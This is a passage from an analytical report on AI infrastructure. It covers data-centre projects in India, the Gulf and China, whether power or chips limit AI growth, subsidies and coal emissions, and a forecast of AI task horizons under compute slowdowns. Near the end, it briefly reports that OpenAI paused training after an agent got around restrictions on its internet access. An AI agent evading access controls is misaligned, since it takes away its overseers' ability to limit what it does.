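The first phases look small for training frontier models. The 168 MW at Meta's site could have powered one of the largest training runs of August 2025, but EPRI and Epoch AI expect the largest runs to need 1 to 2 GW by 2028, when the site is due. Meta says the site will support its global infrastructure, so it may well run AI services for users outside India.

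Demand inside India is hard to judge. AI companies accounted for 78% of the data-centre space leased in 2025, up from 23% in 2024, but some of Rajshekhar's sources had seen little demand from end users. The Bangalore executive expects this to change when good voice systems exist in all 22 official languages. He estimates that one call a day from each of 1.4 billion people would require 4 to 5 GW.

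His figure looks far too high. It comes to about 77 watt-hours per call, more than 200 times the 0.34 watt-hours Sam Altman gave for an average ChatGPT query. A call may include many exchanges, and operators need spare computers for busy hours, but these would hardly explain the whole difference.

### Access to advanced chips

India has far fewer AI chips than its building plans imply. The government's AI programme offers researchers and start-ups about 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised price of about 80 cents per GPU-hour, and plans to add 20,000. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, planned to install more than 20,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips by August 2026. At the 3.1 kW per chip calculated earlier, Yotta's chips would use only about 62 MW.

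The supply of chips depends on American policy as well as money. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have capped India's imports of advanced chips, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 before it took effect. American companies such as Google and Meta are in a stronger position than Indian start-ups, because they already buy or design chips in huge numbers and can choose which country to put them in. If they chose another country, an Indian site could have power and finished buildings but few chips.

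### Subsidies, jobs and coal

The central government has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from data centres owned by Indian companies. State governments add land, electricity and tax concessions. Andhra Pradesh has promised incentives worth 220 billion rupees (about $2.4 billion) for the Google project and 190 billion rupees (about $2.1 billion) for Reliance.

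Part of this is a discount of one rupee per kilowatt-hour for 15 years, though CBC gives ten years for Google's preferential rates. Rajshekhar puts the discount's value for Reliance at up to 31 billion rupees. A 1 GW site running constantly would save more than four times as much, so the state either expects an average draw of only about 240 MW or has capped the discount. It is unclear how the discount will work if Google buys its own power under its new licence.

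Supporters argue that the projects will bring investment, cables and jobs that would otherwise go to another state or country. The Andhra Pradesh government expects 188,000 direct and indirect jobs from the Google hub. Google says a typical development employs about 4,200 construction workers a year for three to five years and then hundreds of specialists. It expects about $688 million of local economic activity a year.

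The subsidy per job depends on which jobs are counted. The $2.4 billion in incentives comes to about $13,000 per job for 188,000 jobs, or almost $5 million per job if only permanent staff at the site are counted and there are 500 of them. The 188,000 figure depends on the hub attracting other businesses to Visakhapatnam, which may happen but is not guaranteed. A central government minister has said the hub will generate 100 billion rupees for Andhra Pradesh. If he meant total revenue, that would be less than half the value of the incentives.

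Critics are right that the public deserves a clearer account of this deal. Google says it fully funds the power upgrades it needs, which should protect other customers from one large cost, but someone still has to pay for the discounted electricity and waived grid charges. Rajshekhar adds that the state is investing in a canal to bring river water to Visakhapatnam and its data centres.

Coal use is the other main objection. The government points out that half of India's generating capacity already uses non-fossil sources, five years ahead of its target. But capacity overstates the share of electricity that these sources produce, because a solar plant generates much less in a year than a coal plant of the same capacity. India is also adding 21 GW of coal capacity, and many existing coal and gas plants could run more. A data centre without enough storage would regularly draw on these plants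 at night.

Generating a constant 1 GW from coal would emit about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly twice as much as generating it from gas. States could prevent much of these emissions by making their incentives conditional on new clean power and batteries that match a site's electricity use hour by hour. Maharashtra, which has the country's largest data-centre market, has instead reduced its clean-energy requirement for data centres to 51%.

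## What power limits mean for the pace of AI progress

A late grid connection in Texas or Visakhapatnam slows AI progress only if it leaves chips idle or keeps a company from buying them. Analysts disagree about how often this happens. Some think electricity now limits the pace of the whole industry, while others think chip production would have limited it anyway.

### From a late connection to a weaker model

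An AI company divides its chips between training new models, running experiments to find better training methods, and serving users. Suppose a company with 2 GW of data centres expects another gigawatt but gets it a year late. For that year, it has a third less computing capacity than it planned. If it had planned to use 1.5 GW to serve users and still does, the capacity left for training and experiments falls from 1.5 GW to 0.5 GW, a cut of two thirds.

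*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the other ways to cope: tighter usage limits, higher prices, smaller models or a worse product. Anthropic has tightened usage limits at busy hours. Microsoft has to divide its computing between Azure cloud customers and its own AI products. According to The Next Web, serving Azure customers brings in revenue now, but neglecting its own products could leave Microsoft further behind in AI.

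Cuts to experiments are the hardest for outsiders to see. Most of a company's research computing goes into experiments, and only a small part into the final training runs of models it releases. A company that runs fewer experiments finds fewer improvements, so its next model may be weaker even if the final training run is as large as planned.

Users notice a compute shortage sooner. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people want grows about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which should still improve. The demand figure is very uncertain because the token counts mix large and small models.

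### One-time delays and lasting slowdowns

A delay that affects every site equally does less damage than a fall in the growth rate. The table starts with one unit of computing capacity, which would triple every year if every site opened on time.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time behind schedule after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on time | 3 | 9 | 81 | None |
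| Every site six months late | 1.7 | 5.2 | 47 | 6 months |
| Growth slows to twofold a year | 2 | 4 | 16 | 18 months |

In the second row, the industry stays six months behind forever. In the third, it falls further behind every year.

Long grid queues mostly cause one-time delays. If a connection starts taking five years instead of three, developers lose two years once, but can avoid repeating the delay by applying two years earlier for later sites. A lasting slowdown would require a limit on how much power developers can add each year, such as the output of turbine and transformer factories.

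A delay at one company's site doesn't necessarily slow the whole industry. NVIDIA can usually sell the chips to someone whose site is ready, and the delayed company can rent computing elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

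The leading companies cannot keep growing faster than the rest of the industry for long. If two companies that together hold 20% of the world's computing capacity quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds chips and power, and an industry-wide shortage would slow them directly.

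### The case that power sets the limit

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, by Maryam Khan Cope, argues that AI capability now depends on how much power is available and how much useful output a whole system gets from each unit of energy, which she measures in tokens per joule. If a country doubles its power supply for AI and gets 40% more tokens from each joule, its output rises 2.8-fold.

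Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year. Without more power, computing capacity would grow by about that much a year, instead of more than doubling as it does now. Cope also cites ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and has told investors that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability."

The best-known evidence for this view is a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on a podcast with Sam Altman that his problem was power rather than a surplus of computing. He said he had chips "sitting in inventory that I can’t plug in" and, according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, lacked "warm shells to plug into." Techzine's *Satya Nadella* defines a shell as an empty data-centre building with power and other infrastructure in place.

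More recent publications make similar claims. The Information reports that gigawatts of capacity are coming online much more slowly than the announcements suggested. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 GW short of power by 2028. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the debate over gas, nuclear and solar misses the harder problem of getting electricity to where people need it.

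The strongest argument that power limits will slow AI progress is that power supply takes longer to expand than AI chip production. Chipmakers can switch some production from phones to AI chips within months, but a utility cannot move a transmission line from one county to another, and large turbines and new high-voltage lines take years to arrive. If chip production keeps growing at its present pace, it will be very hard to expand the power supply fast enough.

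### The case that power is a smaller problem

In a December 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The strongest reason is that AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than other users. Even a premium of $50 per MWh costs a gigawatt site much less than opening a year late, as calculated earlier.

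Developers have many substitutes for an ordinary grid connection, such as installing gas turbines on site or splitting a training run between locations. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the United States has the technical ability to build the gas wells, pipelines and power plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Buyers of advanced chips have much less choice. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all of the memory.

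OpenAI's growth supports this side. The data centres it rents had a combined capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That capacity roughly tripled each year, while many people already called power the main limit. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would still grow about 2.5-fold a year.

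CNAS takes a position between the two. It says power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest limit in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said the bottleneck is his company's wafer supply, "not the power consumption." Altman has said the problem "goes back and forth" and was chips again.

### Testing the two cases

If power were the main limit, unused chips should be piling up in warehouses. Nadella's remark is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because he may have been describing a risk. In Techzine's fuller quotation, he says that a company that can't build fast enough "may actually have" chips it cannot plug in. He clearly said he lacked finished buildings with power, but he gave no number of idle chips.

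No one seems to have published a reliable count of AI chips sitting idle for lack of power. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were working if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Because these installation times are assumed, the estimates cannot show how much of the delay was due to power. The cloud company CoreWeave said its installation time had fallen from about three months to weeks by late 2025, which does not suggest that waits for electricity were getting longer.

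AI capacity also kept growing quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November it put the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, a little less than the tripling Epoch AI estimated for 2025, though the two figures may measure slightly different things. Chips that are sold are not always running, but Anthropic's spending on computing is further evidence of growth, since a company is unlikely to spend so much on computers it can't switch on. That spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing fourfold a year.

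Prices are harder to interpret. Developers have paid heavily to get power quickly, most visibly at xAI's turbine plant in Southaven. This shows that power is scarce, but also that developers can often buy it. According to CNAS, renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips were available. A shortage of either chips or power could explain this, since the rental price includes electricity.

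Memory prices distinguish the two explanations better. The prices of some types of standard memory rose by more than 600% in 2025. If unpowered chips were filling warehouses, chipmakers would have ordered less memory, and prices should have fallen. TSMC also reportedly turned down requests from NVIDIA and Broadcom for more production.

A power shortage could limit AI progress without leaving any chips idle because, as CNAS points out, a company that expects to run short of power will order fewer chips. But suppliers have refused chip orders, which suggests that customers wanted more chips than they could get, even after allowing for the power they expected to have.

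In 2026, chip production probably limited the industry's total growth, while power had more influence on where the chips went and which companies could use them first. Wei does not expect TSMC's supply to meet demand until 2027, and the shortages of turbines and transformers will last longer than that, so power may later become the main limit on growth and Cope's argument may yet prove right.

### Memory, packaging and money

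AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory dies on top of each other so that data can move quickly. A gigabyte of it takes three to four times as many wafers to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The manufacturers cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and a new factory takes years to build. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three large producers, has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that American carmakers, medical device makers and retailers asked the government for help in June 2026 because AI data centres were using so much of the supply.

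Logic chips, which do the calculations, are also scarce. TSMC's most heavily used production lines for AI chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by year's end, partly because the company postponed maintenance. Customers have booked its newest lines through 2028. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, but a new plant takes two to four years or more to build.

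Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one unit, was the main bottleneck in 2023. The bottleneck has since eased, though it reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

Money could become the next limit. Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world economy. Once the leading companies use most of the available chips, spending would have to more than double each year to keep their computing power growing fourfold a year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

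A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, also expects training compute to grow more slowly after that year. It calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems rose about 160-fold in four years, from the 24,000 chips used for GPT-4 to the Abilene site. Progress would continue during a slowdown, because companies could keep adding chips at a steady rate and replace old chips with better ones. Slower growth would also reduce the pressure on the grid, so forecasts that combine severe shortages of money and power probably count the same slowdown twice.

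### How a compute slowdown would affect AI capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to estimate how much slower growth in computing power would delay more capable AI. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed this measure and found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

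The model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on the compute used for training, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. An A of 2 means that the company gets as much from its training compute as it would from twice as much with the original methods. The algorithms in turn improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E. In the long run, this gives:

growth of A = r × growth of E

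growth of Y = k × (growth of C + r × growth of E)

Here r measures how much algorithms improve with more experiments, after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, and k measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. Growth means the exponential growth rate, so a quantity that doubles every eight months has half the growth of one that doubles every four. If companies keep dividing their research compute in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate as their total research compute, and the time horizon's growth is proportional to that rate.

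This holds only if k stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does from the steady growth rates of compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025. In their data for OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same pace.

They also tested the claim on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. If k is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The estimate of k was about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same algorithms raised the time horizon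 by about 37%.

The test is useful, but it covers only two model families, and many of the time horizons are estimates based on other benchmarks. The line also flattens slightly for the largest models, which may mean extra compute brings smaller gains as models grow.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They compared the result with a continuation of the past trend.

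| Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

Delays are longer for tasks that take more time or ones AI must complete more reliably, because AI would reach them later, after more years of slow growth. If extra compute also brings smaller gains for larger models, as the flattening suggests, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. The forecast has no separate term for electricity, so it applies equally to a slowdown caused by a shortage of power, chips or money.

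Suppose a model can complete 16-hour tasks today, and slower compute growth lengthens the doubling time for task length from four months to eight. In a year, models could then complete tasks of about 45 hours instead of 128.

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Time horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64-fold | 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work |
| 8 months | 8-fold | 128 hours, just over three weeks of work |

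At the slower rate, six-month tasks would arrive after four years instead of two. If the only change were a one-time delay of six months to every data centre, these tasks would arrive after two and a half years.

### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.5 each year, but this estimate is very rough, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37. If algorithmic progress continued at 3.5 times a year while training compute stayed flat, the time horizon would still double about every 14 or 15 months.

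In their model it would not continue, because better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need chips. This assumption, the paper's most important, rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast would no longer hold once such an acceleration began.

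In another version of the model, researchers matter as well as chips. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%, nearly as much as when only chips matter. On the model's figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to compensate. OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, so AI would have to supply nearly all of that labour.

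Recent evidence on whether AI can do AI research is mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February, although the company's own models made the ratings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which six models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met the standard expected of an employee. AI systems doing research also run on chips, so a power shortage would limit how many could run.

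The trend in time horizons challenges the proportional model more directly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months, much shorter than the seven months in the paper's data. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so its growth did not speed up to match. Better training methods may therefore have become more important than the model assumes. This is uncertain because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the newest models have reached.

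Safety problems also slowed some training in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. If progress looks slower in late 2026 or early 2027, these pauses will be part of the reason, so limits on power and chips won't account for all of it.

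### China's power and its shortage of chips

The University of Washington describes the United States as short of power and China as short of chips. China can build power plants and transmission lines faster, but American export rules limit the chips it can buy, and its own chipmakers are far behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15%.

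Plentiful electricity helps China to use less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. The GB200 systems described earlier need about 0.9 kW. The Huawei site therefore needs more than twice as much electricity for the same work, which is expensive but manageable for a country with power to spare. Cope similarly warns that export controls may become a cost for China instead of a barrier.

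Electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of chips. The Horinger site has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which makes its total computing output roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but the gap in computing per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, so NVIDIA's output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, and in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

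American export policy could ease China's shortage of AI chips much faster than Chinese factories could. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would equal nearly a fifth of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide at the end of 2025. At the 1.5 kW per chip that Colossus needed, they would use 4.5 GW, which China could supply more easily than the United States could.

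NVIDIA's chip sales to China had stalled by March 2026 because of uncertainty about the rules, and the company moved the production capacity to newer chips for American customers. While factories are full, making chips for China leaves fewer for American companies.

How each country divides its chips also matters. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* imagines China putting 10% of the world's computing into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. A series of serious power delays at the American company could remove much of that lead. But the scenario assumes that China has 15% of the world's computing. It may struggle to keep that share if its chip supply grows much more slowly than everyone else's.

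China's advantage in power is more likely to matter after 2030. A commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China could overtake the United States then if it learns to make the most advanced chip-printing machines just as American power shortages worsen. This is speculation, but both conditions are plausible. If China can make enough good chips, the years it takes to build a transmission line in the United States will become a much more serious disadvantage.

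### What the Gulf and India could add by 2028

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the Gulf states, with their energy and capital, as rivals to the United States for new data centres. It also notes that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. A single very large site can therefore change a region's position considerably, even if it adds little to the world total.

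Ostrovsky extrapolated that the United States would reach 100 GW in 2030. If it does, and keeps about three quarters of the world total, that total would be around 73 GW at the end of 2028, assuming it grows by a constant percentage each year from 30 GW at the end of 2025. The projects described in earlier sections would provide only a small part of this.

| Capacity by the end of 2028 | Cautious case | Optimistic case |
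|---|---|---|
| UAE: Stargate UAE | 0.2 GW | 1 GW |
| Saudi Arabia: Oxagon and Amazon | 0.15 GW | 0.15 GW |
| India: Reliance's first building and Meta's site at Jamnagar | 0.3 GW | 0.3 GW |
| India: Google at Visakhapatnam | None | 1 GW |
| Total | 0.65 GW | 2.45 GW |
| Share of 73 GW | 1% | 3% |

Even the optimistic case equals only about six weeks of worldwide growth at that point. Smaller projects would add some capacity, but Google is very unlikely to have its full gigawatt by 2028, since only the first phase is due that year. Epoch AI similarly concluded in April 2026 that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war would probably not derail the growth of AI computing, although it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

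The Gulf and Indian sites would increase the world's total computing only if power is the limit. If chip production is the limit, each gigawatt of chips installed in Abu Dhabi leaves a gigawatt less for other sites. Each country's share of the total would change a little, but American companies would probably still use much of the computing.

A foreign gigawatt could matter more to a single company. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027, a full gigawatt in the UAE would be about 8% of its capacity. Losing it would set the company back by about a month at its expected rate of growth.
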